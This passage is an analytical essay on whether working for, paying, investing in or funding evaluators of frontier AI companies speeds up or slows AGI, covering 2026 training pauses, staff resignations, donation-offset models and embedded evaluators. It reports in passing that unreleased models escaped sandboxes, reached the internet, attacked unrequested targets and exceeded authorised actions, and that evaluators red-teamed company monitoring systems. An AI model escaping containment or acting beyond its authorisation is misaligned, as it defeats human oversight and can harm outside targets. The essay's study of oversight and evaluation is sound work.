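Anthropic can also affect the law. Critics complain that it lobbied against parts of SB 1047, a California safety bill, including the power to act against a developer before any serious harm had occurred. Removing such a power weakens the bill for every company it covers. If legislators trust a careful developer more than they trust its competitors, that developer can do more than its competitors to strengthen or weaken a law.

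Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's own company is winning. A slowdown that applied to everybody would preserve its lead. In the race model, a secure leader also takes more precautions, so a company that wanted only to win could ask for the same rule as one that wanted only to prevent a disaster. We can therefore infer little about Amodei's motives from his proposal, and the rule could be good whatever they are.

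### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the race model behaves similarly, taking fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Such a rule allows a pause only when the company is well ahead, but in the model the danger is greatest when the race is close.

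The employee who had joined in 2021 had said he would quit over a severe or wilful violation of this policy. A commenter asked him what the policy was worth if Anthropic was likely to rewrite it once it became too burdensome. But a company that keeps its pledge to stop when no one else does may just let somebody worse win the race. A pledge that depends on what rivals do can be sensible, but then outsiders need to know how large a lead counts as significant.

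Both companies nevertheless held back later that year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August and shifted resources towards safety, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. In September another of its models used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI paused again and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments, which uncovered previously unknown software flaws. It resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after a pause of 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

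During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*) and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). The launches show that neither company delayed its plans to match the pause, but they don't prove that either sped up to take advantage of it, because both had presumably done most of the training earlier.

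Anthropic's six-week delay, from November to January, came after OpenAI had resumed training. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay did not follow an accident, according to Amodei.

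Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. He has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait and will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. But he presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

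Outsiders can't easily tell how much these pauses slowed anything. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of initial training and would spend the six weeks improving those models, as it might have done anyway. Another thought an insider would expose such a trick. Anthropic's staffing changes are better evidence. The company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to add more than 100, including leaders of its capabilities work. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

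The events of 2026 are poor evidence about the advice not to accelerate. OpenAI stopped because its models had escaped, and it would probably have stopped even if nobody had asked it to slow down. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for days or weeks without dropping out of the race, but not that it could stop for a year.

One of the commenters explained why Anthropic doesn't stop altogether. If a developer thinks things would go right 80% of the time in its own hands and only 60% of the time in a rival's, stopping alone is a bad bet. But that comparison assumes the developer will finish first if it continues. If its chance of finishing first is one in three, the overall risk is about 33% if it stays and 40% if it leaves. Leaving would then break even if it made the remaining companies only a sixth less dangerous. Any company can also believe that it is the careful one. If three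 developers each put the chance of things going right at 80% in their own hands and 60% in either rival's, all three will carry on, and at least two of them will be wrong.

Amodei says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and many American politicians agree. In the race model, a developer who holds that view has high enmity (e) towards its Chinese rivals and will accept more danger to beat them. Amodei has also asked the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety, which could lower e. We can't tell from the model whether that view or the call for coordination has the larger effect.

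### Who is left on the staff

A defender of Anthropic, replying to the critic on LessWrong, made a similar argument about employees. He wrote that asking people who worry about AI to avoid capabilities work mainly leaves that work to people who care less about the danger, and that any slowing of progress is a smaller effect. He wondered how much extra time would make this worthwhile.

An example with invented numbers gives a rough answer. A company needs five years to build AGI, and the most cautious tenth of its staff leaves. New recruits and the remaining staff replace 80% of their output, so the company loses 2% of its total output. The project then takes 61.2 months (60/0.98) instead of 60, a delay of about five weeks. If a year's delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, five weeks cuts it by about 0.2 of a point. Leaving therefore helps only if the cautious staff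 would have cut the risk by less than that by staying.

The answer changes a lot with the share of output that the company can replace:

| Output replaced | Delay | Risk removed if a year is worth 2 points | Risk removed if a year is worth 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 months | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 3.2 months | 0.5 points | 0.13 points |
| 80% | 5 weeks | 0.2 points | 0.05 points |
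| 95% | 9 days | 0.05 points | 0.01 points |

Most of these estimated delays are probably too long. If a company is limited more by its supply of chips than by its number of engineers, losing 2% of its research output slows it by less than 2%. If a rival would have built AGI first anyway, the company's delay doesn't change when AGI arrives. AI is also taking over some of the research, and the more it does, the less a departing engineer slows the company down. UNN reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

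But some people are much harder to replace. If the cautious tenth includes the few who know how to make a huge training run work, their departure could cause months of delay. The effect also depends on what they do next. If they move to safety research elsewhere, the world gains from their research as well as from the delay. If they start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did, they may speed up AI by leaving.

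The table applies to people who do capabilities work. Someone on a safety team does little to speed up the project, so if she leaves, the company reaches AGI at about the same time, with less safety work done. The argument for leaving is weakest for safety staff, unless their presence makes the company look safer than it is.

The comparison also depends on how much the cautious tenth would achieve by staying. Their caution matters only if they can act on it. An engineer who worries a lot about the danger but spends her days making training runs more efficient may speed up AI as much as a colleague who never thinks about it.

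### How much influence insiders have

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent about seven years investigating AI risk for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and explained his decision publicly. He joined even though he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company to develop superintelligence with what people know today.

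In his careful version of the argument from influence, frontier companies can do some things better than others can, such as showing how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting suitable laws. For this reason he thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He didn't consider this decisive, because he was asking whether his own presence would help. He thinks some people he knows do good inside institutions that probably do harm.

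Few people who fear AI could influence a model more directly than someone who helps write its rules. But Carlsmith worried that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions wouldn't help much with those. He thought the work was worth trying anyway, partly because instructions could also cause problems when a system follows them. He wrote this before starting the job, so his account can't show whether he got the influence he hoped for.

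He also considered the complaint that Anthropic was already hiring too many of the people who work on AI safety. This is a good reason to doubt that each additional cautious employee adds as much as the last. If a company already has hundreds, one more may change little, and she might achieve more in a government or a university. At a company with hardly any, her views would be rarer, but fewer colleagues would listen.

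OpenAI's history is discouraging for anyone who hopes to influence a lab from inside. Anthropic's founders included people who had led OpenAI's most important research, so they had about as much influence there as employees can have. According to their critic, Amodei expected OpenAI's executives to take their time releasing the models his team had built, but the company quickly turned GPT-3 into a commercial product. If researchers that senior couldn't control the release of their own model, a new recruit should expect to control very little.

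Employees can also influence a company by threatening to leave. The threat works best when the company can't easily replace them, which is also when leaving would delay it most. A private list of reasons to quit, like the one kept by the employee who joined in 2021, puts less pressure on managers than a public one would, because they don't know exactly what would make him leave. People also have some influence when they turn down a job and explain why, as Amodei's recruits did with other companies. Somebody who follows the advice not to accelerate can do the same to Anthropic.

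In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety and were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Both companies had already lost prominent employees over safety.

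Coxon evidently thought he could do more by leaving, and it is hard to imagine his work inside reaching as many people. But people listened to him because he had worked there. Someone who had refused the job three years earlier would have had a much smaller audience. His case therefore gives some support to joining a company and being ready to resign publicly, an option that neither side of the argument about staff usually considers. Few people can do the same, since the public will lose interest if researchers resign every week.

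Days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. The reasons he gave were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weaker models of the time. Pressure from employees may have made his decision easier, but nothing he wrote shows that it changed his mind.

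### What a company does to its employees' views

The argument for staying assumes that a worried employee remains worried. Carlsmith listed several reasons she might not. She spends her days with colleagues who have chosen the same employer. Her income depends on the company, and if she owns shares, she loses money when it gives up revenue for safety. She may also say less in public, even without a formal rule against speaking, because people would assume she speaks for the company or because she doesn't want to embarrass her friends.

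He tried to guard against this. He had already published many of his views on AI, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic. Before he accepted the job, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval only to write about his work there. He also meant to arrange his finances so that he could leave comfortably and cope if the shares lost their value. But he refused to promise that his opinions would never move towards his colleagues' views, since his colleagues might be right.

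Carlsmith gives no data on how often companies change their employees' minds, and the anecdotes are mixed. Some Anthropic employees, when asked about the supposed promise not to push the frontier, called it a bit odd and changed the subject. The company may have made them complacent, or they may have been relaxed about it before they joined. After three years, Coxon was alarmed enough to resign. The capabilities researcher who sees a 25% chance of a horrible mistake still has doubts but has stayed in his job.

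Comparing employees with outsiders can't settle this, because people who worry less are more willing to join. A better study would ask people for their views when they receive a job offer and again a few years later, then compare those who accepted with those who declined. It would have to include people who had since resigned, or the most worried employees would drop out of the results.

Even a modest drift would matter in the earlier illustration. Suppose the cautious tenth would cut the risk by 0.3 of a point if they all stayed and remained cautious, compared with 0.2 if they left. If 15% of those who are still cautious stop being so each year, only 44% of the group will be cautious after five years, when the most dangerous decisions are likely to come. Their presence would then cut the risk by about 0.13 of a point, so leaving at the start would have been better. With a drift of 5% a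 year, 77% would still be cautious, and staying would have been slightly better.

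## Paying AI companies, investing in them and funding safety evaluations

Someone who takes seriously the advice not to speed up AGI has to think about her money as well as her career. Most people who worry about AGI will never get a job offer from a frontier developer, but many already pay one, typically $20 a month for a chatbot. Subscribing, buying shares in AI companies, and donating to nonprofits that test AI models could each speed up AGI or help make it safer.

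### What a subscription does

In 2025 a Claude subscriber posted an estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. The subscriber wanted to know how much to give to AI safety to cancel the harm from each dollar paid to an AI company. The calculation needs no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. It puts the donation per dollar at

v × e × H/S,

where

- v is the number of dollars that $1 of revenue adds to the company's valuation. The middle figure is 7, because a typical startup is worth about seven times its yearly revenue. Anthropic had recently raised money at 36 times.
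- e is the share of its valuation that the company raises from investors and spends, between 5% and 20%.
- S is what all frontier AI companies will spend in 2026, which the subscriber put at $66 billion.
- H is what safety nonprofits would have to spend to cancel all the harm from those companies. The subscriber assumed that nonprofits were spending $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough.

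At the middle of each range, $1 of revenue adds $7 to the valuation, and the company raises and spends 12.5% of that, or 88 cents. If nonprofits spend $65 million a year and need to spend 55 times as much, H is about $3.6 billion, which is 5.4 cents for every dollar of the $66 billion. The donation is then 0.88 × 5.4 cents, or a little under five cents.

The full model draws each input at random from a wide range and repeats the multiplication many times. The median result is 6 cents per dollar, but the mean is 87 cents. Someone who pays $240 a year would owe about $14 by the median and $209 by the mean.

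The mean is so far above the median because the model multiplies several uncertain numbers. The product can't fall below zero, but it can be enormous if a few inputs are high together. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the usual shape for such products, a mean 14.5 times the median implies that only about one run in eight exceeds the mean, and that the highest 1% of runs supply about half of it. Even the highest values the subscriber mentioned (a valuation of 36 times revenue, 20% of it spent and $10 billion to cancel the harm) give only $1.09, so a mean of 87 cents must depend on runs well beyond those values. The mean is the right number for someone who wants to cover the average harm, but it is less trustworthy than the median because it depends mostly on how far the guesses extend into cases nobody has examined.

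The $66 billion figure is also miscalculated. The subscriber counted about $63 billion raised by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, and assumed that these companies account for half of AI spending and that the money would last 18 months. That comes to $84 billion a year, and using this figure lowers the answer by about a fifth.

Updating the spending figure is a larger correction. Tom's Hardware reported, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, that those four companies alone planned to spend that much on data centres and other equipment. Much of that isn't for frontier models, but it makes $660 billion, ten times the original figure, a reasonable value to try. If nothing else changes, the mean falls to 8.7 cents and the median to 0.6 cents.

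This result is strange because an industry that spends ten times as much on building AGI presumably does more harm in total, yet in the model it does the same amount. This happens because H is based on the budgets of safety nonprofits and doesn't depend on what AI companies spend. If total harm really were fixed, an extra dollar wouldn't add to it, and the subscriber would owe nothing. The model instead assigns each dollar an equal share of the total, which is right only if harm rises in proportion to spending.

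If H grows as Sᵇ, an extra dollar adds b × H/S. The table shows the mean donation per dollar when spending is ten times as high:

| How total harm responds | Equal share of the total | Harm an extra dollar adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (b = 0) | 9 cents | Nothing |
| Rises about threefold (b = 0.5) | 28 cents | 14 cents |
| Rises tenfold (b = 1) | 87 cents | 87 cents |

In the last row, the size of the industry no longer matters. The answer depends on how many dollars of safety work make up for a dollar of AI spending, which nobody has measured. There may be no such number, and the subscriber conceded that money alone clearly cannot make AI safe.

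Another forum user suggested a simpler rule, which is to treat the $20 as if the company had found it on the ground and to assume that a percentage rise in safety spending cancels an equal percentage rise in capabilities spending. With $65 million going to safety and $66 billion to AI, the donation needed is a tenth of a cent per dollar, or 24 cents a year. The user thought $10 a year would be more than enough and declined to think about it further.

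By the model's middle values, a subscriber who cancels takes about $210 a year out of the industry's $66 billion in spending, or three parts in a billion. If AGI is five years away and progress slows in proportion to spending, she delays it by half a second. A million people who cancel delay it by about six days, or by 14 hours if the industry spends $660 billion. Even these figures may overstate the delay, because a company that loses a heavy user can use the computers that served her for research.

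If 2,000 people work on AI safety, a delay of half a second gives them about 17 extra minutes of work between them. A safety researcher who gets more than 17 extra minutes of useful work out of five years with a chatbot makes up for losing that time, so giving up the tool is probably a mistake for her. Somebody who uses it to plan holidays would do a tiny amount of good by cancelling and give up very little, but almost any other way of helping would achieve more.

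### Paying and then donating

Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety advocate, made an earlier offset when GPT-4 was new. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, he planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and donate the same amount. Half went to MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, and half to GovAI, which studies how governments should handle it. He had no principled reason for matching the fee exactly, but it was a ratio that other people might naturally choose too. The subscriber who built the 2025 model also rounded 87 cents up to a dollar and decided to give an extra $240 a year.

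Ladish thought OpenAI was behaving recklessly, yet he didn't advise worried people to stop paying it. He found chatbots so useful that he expected people who refused to use them to fall behind, including in alignment and policy work. He mainly wanted people to notice when they contribute to harm.

The usual objection is that a donor who wants to do as much good as possible should give to the best cause she can find, regardless of her subscriptions. Ladish accepted much of this, but thought that a public offset shows other people that the donor cares enough to pay, which makes it easier for them to cooperate. This is a reason to announce the donation, but it doesn't show that the amount is right.

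An offset also has to be extra money. If a donor already gives $1,000 a year to AI safety and relabels $240 of it as an offset, she hasn't offset anything. The charity must be able to use the money, too. MIRI's staff told Ladish that they weren't badly short of funds, although they could use more.

### Investing in order to give

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has followed a similar policy on a much larger scale. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he put more than $100 million into over 100 startups to "displace money that doesn't care", hoping to steer AI towards safety, but by 2023 he thought he had failed. He led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. EA Forum's *Anthropic* lists the other investors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

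Tallinn has since described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found its first investors without him, perhaps at a better price. His donations depend on his wealth, and the world needs them most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares do best.

The replacement argument is strong when applied to money. Suppose a donor invests $1 million, and others would have supplied 95% of it if she hadn't. The company has $50,000 more because of her. At the subscription model's middle rate of 5.4 cents per dollar, $2,700 in safety donations would offset that. If her shares triple in value, she has $2 million of profit to give away. Even if nobody would have replaced her, she would need to donate only $54,000.

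Tallinn's last reason would apply even if AI shares returned no more than other shares on average. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly, and a dollar given to safety does three units of good in the fast case and one in the slow case. Ordinary shares double in both cases, so a dollar invested in them does four units of good on average. AI shares rise to 3.5 times their price in the fast case and lose half their value in the slow case. They also double on average, but a dollar invested in them does 5.5 units of good on average, because they return more in the case where each dollar does more good.

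These calculations leave out how an investor's endorsement can help a company. Tallinn accepts that investing signalled approval, which made him hesitate at the time, and that pointing to safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic to recruit. Other investors could easily have supplied the money, but his endorsement would have been harder to replace. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest, and that is hard to disprove because people dispute whether Anthropic has done more good than harm.

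Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for decades, had a chance to invest in Anthropic and declined. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something that he thought increased the risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. (Critics have raised a related argument about people who reason alike and so decide alike, but Dai doesn't rely on it.)

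Someone later asked him whether he regretted missing a roughly 350-fold return, which could have paid for a lot of good. He didn't, partly because he doubts he could have spent the money well. He finds it hard to identify people or projects he is confident won't do more harm than good, and he has often regretted his earlier attempts. He would have wanted the donations to be clearly beneficial before investing to fund them.

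A huge return makes this worry more serious. If $1 million becomes $350 million and the donations do slightly more harm than good, the return has multiplied the harm. Tallinn agrees that the problem is real. He says that uncertainty about whether a grant helps or hurts comes up repeatedly in debates at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives much of his money. He has still kept investing and giving. The two men disagree more about how well anybody can spend the profits than about how much money an AI company gains from one investor.

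### How much safety money comes from AI

Anyone who funds safety from AI profits also affects who can afford to criticise AI companies. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, estimates that Tallinn gave over $51 million in 2024 and has given over $150 million in his lifetime. It also estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given $336 million to AI safety since 2014, about 60% of the field's outside funding. The site rates its own pages on the subject 55 to 59 out of 100 for quality. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

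The largest donors to AI safety were therefore among the first investors in Anthropic. But their fortunes came originally from Facebook and Skype, and Tallinn has said that his giving also depends on cryptocurrency prices, so not all their donations came from AI wealth. The share that came from selling AI stock is hard to establish, partly because about half of Tallinn's philanthropy doesn't appear on his public list. That share was probably small at first, since early investors in Anthropic couldn't readily sell their stock. It should grow now that the company has sold shares to the public.

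AI companies also pay for safety work directly. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year each, which is at least twice the highest budget that the subscription model assumed for the whole nonprofit field.

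Donors are also giving more. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, according to its *Updates*. The subscription model's figure of $30 million to $100 million a year is out of date, so the model probably underestimates H if the field still needs 10 to 100 times what it spends. If the extra money has narrowed that gap, the multiplier should fall instead.

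When AI companies and their shareholders supply this much of the money, a gift from a donor without ties to them also lets an organisation publish results that embarrass the companies without worrying about its income. This matters most for safety evaluators, whose job is to judge the companies.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns some income from a small contract with the European AI Office. It receives grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so some of its money probably comes indirectly from an investor in Anthropic. AI companies give it free access to their models and a significant number of free tokens, the units they use to charge for model use.

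METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier appeal for donors in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from ordinary lab employees as long as they made up less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Refusing employees' money removes one of those incentives, but METR still can't do much of its work unless developers give it access.

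Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI and builds benchmarks, accepts more from companies. Its *Funders* page lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, nearly half of it in October 2026, as well as work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. To avoid subsidising its partners, Epoch aims to charge at least what a consulting firm would. It also asks for full editorial control over anything it can publish. Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares and gives a reason similar to Tallinn's, that these investments gain value when its work matters most.

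Some evaluators depend on a developer more directly. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, evaluates Anthropic's models. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms embedded in a lab shouldn't have other significant business with it.

AI companies can also give products instead of cash. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, lists $120,000 of ChatGPT and coding access from OpenAI in 2026 (MATS's *Financial Transparency*). That is a small sum for either side, and it helps researchers work. Anyone who worries about paying for subscriptions should mind this gift less, because it gives people who think OpenAI may be endangering the world access to its products without paying the company.

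### How evaluations hold developers back

A safety evaluation slows AI only if somebody acts on it, and lawmakers can. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about AI agents that had attacked outside targets. METR also helps the European AI Office assess the danger of losing control of AI. Legislators can write more precise rules if they have heard a specific account of how a model escaped rather than only a general warning.

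Companies can also promise in advance to act on an evaluation's results. METR prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to a model's measured abilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. Under such a policy, a company has to act on results it could otherwise ignore, unless it rewrites the policy first, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

The clearest case of a withheld product is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to launch it, so the tests probably made a difference.

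But OpenAI can withhold a release without slowing AGI much, because the model already exists and the company can go on learning from it. It loses revenue and rivals can't copy the unreleased model, both of which may delay later models a little. METR argued in January 2025 that AI can be dangerous before its release, so pre-release testing alone is not enough. If the danger is that a model helps the company build its successor, shelving the product may leave most of that danger in place. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 affected development more directly, but they followed accidents rather than routine evaluations.

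Outside evaluators have also improved companies' defences. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found weaknesses the companies hadn't known about. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it expected Anthropic to change the public version and published a second review to cover the changes. This work need not delay AGI, so it is a reason to fund evaluations only for donors who value safety apart from any delay.

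### How evaluations may speed things up

A test that measures danger usually also measures ability, so a developer can use it to find and fix what its model does badly. Scale AI, which the US AI Safety Institute chose as an outside evaluator, advertised this as a benefit in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. The company wrote that testing helps developers understand their models' capabilities, and that they can use this understanding to "improve performance before deployment".

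FrontierMath is a stronger example because an AI company helped pay for it. Epoch AI developed this collection of very hard maths problems with OpenAI's support in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 OpenAI commissioned an audit of the data and a verifier for a related set of unsolved problems. Coefficient Giving, which funds much of AI safety, also contributed $70,000 to improve the benchmark.

OpenAI gains a hard test for its models, and a high score is good publicity. A verifier, which checks answers automatically, could be even more useful, because OpenAI can also use it during training to identify which of a model's attempts succeeded. Everyone else gains a better idea of how good AI is at mathematics. Epoch AI openly says that many of its projects may help to advance AI, that its staff disagree about whether this is good for the world, and that it chooses projects for their value to public understanding.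 FrontierMath therefore doesn't count as acceleration by the intention test, though it probably does by the contribution test. The counterfactual effect is harder to judge, because OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write problems for a private test, from which the public would have learned nothing.

Evaluations can also attract money. METR's *Why donate?* describes its measurements of the tasks that AI can complete as "central to forecasts" of when AI will transform the world. Investors read such forecasts. Sequoia Capital's equities fund commissioned research from Epoch AI on trends in reinforcement learning, and the investment firm Bridgewater has consulted Epoch. The same chart may alarm a legislator and persuade an investor that the next model will be very valuable. But a METR experiment found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, which should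 make an investor more cautious. The effect of honest measurement on investment therefore depends on whether AI is improving faster or slower than people already believe.

Favourable evaluations may also give a company permission to continue developing AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October 2026 that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down. If legislators accept this, evaluators may help prevent stricter laws that would otherwise follow an accident.

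After METR did some informal work on GPT-4 and Claude, people assumed that it had approved both models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that this work was not an audit and didn't provide meaningful oversight. METR had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Work like this can give a company's product a reputation for having been tested, without any risk that the tester will object in public.

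### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators of 2026 have much more access, though how much varies with the agreement. METR has six employees at Anthropic with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside OpenAI. They were METR, Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce, which studies how models behave, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. These are the terms of some of the agreements:

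| Evaluator and company | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, which Anthropic can't veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
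| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with six staff for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | A report, with redactions and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the participating staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Under the rule about internal models, if the most dangerous model is one that OpenAI never releases, Transluce can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board about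 it but not the public.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats its right to explain the limits of its work as essential. It can say that a redaction weakened its conclusions even when it can't reveal what OpenAI removed. This makes it harder for a company to present a narrow assessment as a general approval, but only if journalists and legislators read about those limits.

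OpenAI's agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but complains that the pilots are short, that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he thinks matters most. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance against the company, but Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

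thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Debugging can remove a dangerous habit from a model, but it can also rescue an expensive training run that would otherwise have failed. Of the four arrangements, this is the one most likely to speed up AI, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. That gives it a chance to find something alarming before the model is finished, when OpenAI could still stop.

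The companies keep a lot of control in all these arrangements. They choose which evaluators to let in, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. An embedded evaluator can therefore restrain a company only if its public reports, including any account of missing evidence, embarrass the company or inform someone with the power to stop it.

### What would show which effect is larger

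Most of the evidence so far consists of single cases, and people can easily find one for either side. Developers could provide better evidence about restraint by lodging their training and release schedules with a trusted outsider before each evaluation. The outsider would later compare the schedules with what happened. Suppose that out of 20 evaluations, 17 change nothing, two delay a product by a fortnight and one stops a training run for three months. If only the stopped run delays later models, and by the full three months, the average delay is about four and a half days per evaluation. The programme slows AI overall if evaluations speed it up in other ways by less than that on average.

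The same records would show whether favourable findings lead companies to speed up. If developers regularly bring a training run forward after a good report, evaluators are giving permission as well as warnings. If alarming reports never change a schedule, the evaluations might still improve the companies' defences, but there would be little reason to think they slow AI development.

To learn whether benchmarks act as targets, researchers could write two similar tests in each of 20 subjects. They would choose ten subjects at random, publish one of the two tests in each, and keep all the other tests secret. If models then improve faster on the secret tests in those ten subjects than on the secret tests in the other ten, publishing a benchmark speeds up real progress. If they improve faster only on the published tests, developers have just taught their models those tests. Faster progress in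 the ten chosen subjects could also mean slower progress in the other ten, so researchers would have to check whether the average across all 20 rose faster than before.

Effects on laws and investment are harder to measure, because an evaluation is only one of many things that legislators and investors hear about. Researchers could at least count how often legislators cite evaluations to support a restriction and how often companies cite them to oppose one.

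Until such evidence exists, a donor can judge by the type of work. An investigation into why a model escaped, or a test of whether a company's monitoring would notice an escape, gives developers little help in making AI more capable, and it may give a government a reason to act. A public benchmark of mathematical or programming skill provides warning of new capabilities, but it also gives developers a target. Someone who wants to follow the advice not to speed up AGI has much better grounds for funding the investigation than the benchmark, and that choice matters far more than the $20 a month she pays an AI company.

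## What public campaigns to slow AI have done

People who fear AI also spend money and time on public campaigns to slow it, such as open letters, essays and lobbying. A campaign's effects can differ from those of the slowdown it promotes. For example, a six-month pause might make the world safer, but a letter demanding one might only annoy the people who could carry it out. A letter might also persuade a government to prepare for an emergency, even if the pause itself would achieve nothing. Judging a campaign requires comparing what followed it with what would have happened anyway, and so far whatever followed has always had another plausible cause.

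### Whether warnings inspired the AI companies

The most serious accusation against people who warn about AI is that they started the race to build it. An essay in the magazine Palladium claims that they inspired the creation of OpenAI and other leading developers by spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful. Warnings could have this effect because an ambitious reader may accept that the technology would be enormously powerful but not that it would probably be dangerous, or may accept both and decide to build it before somebody worse does.

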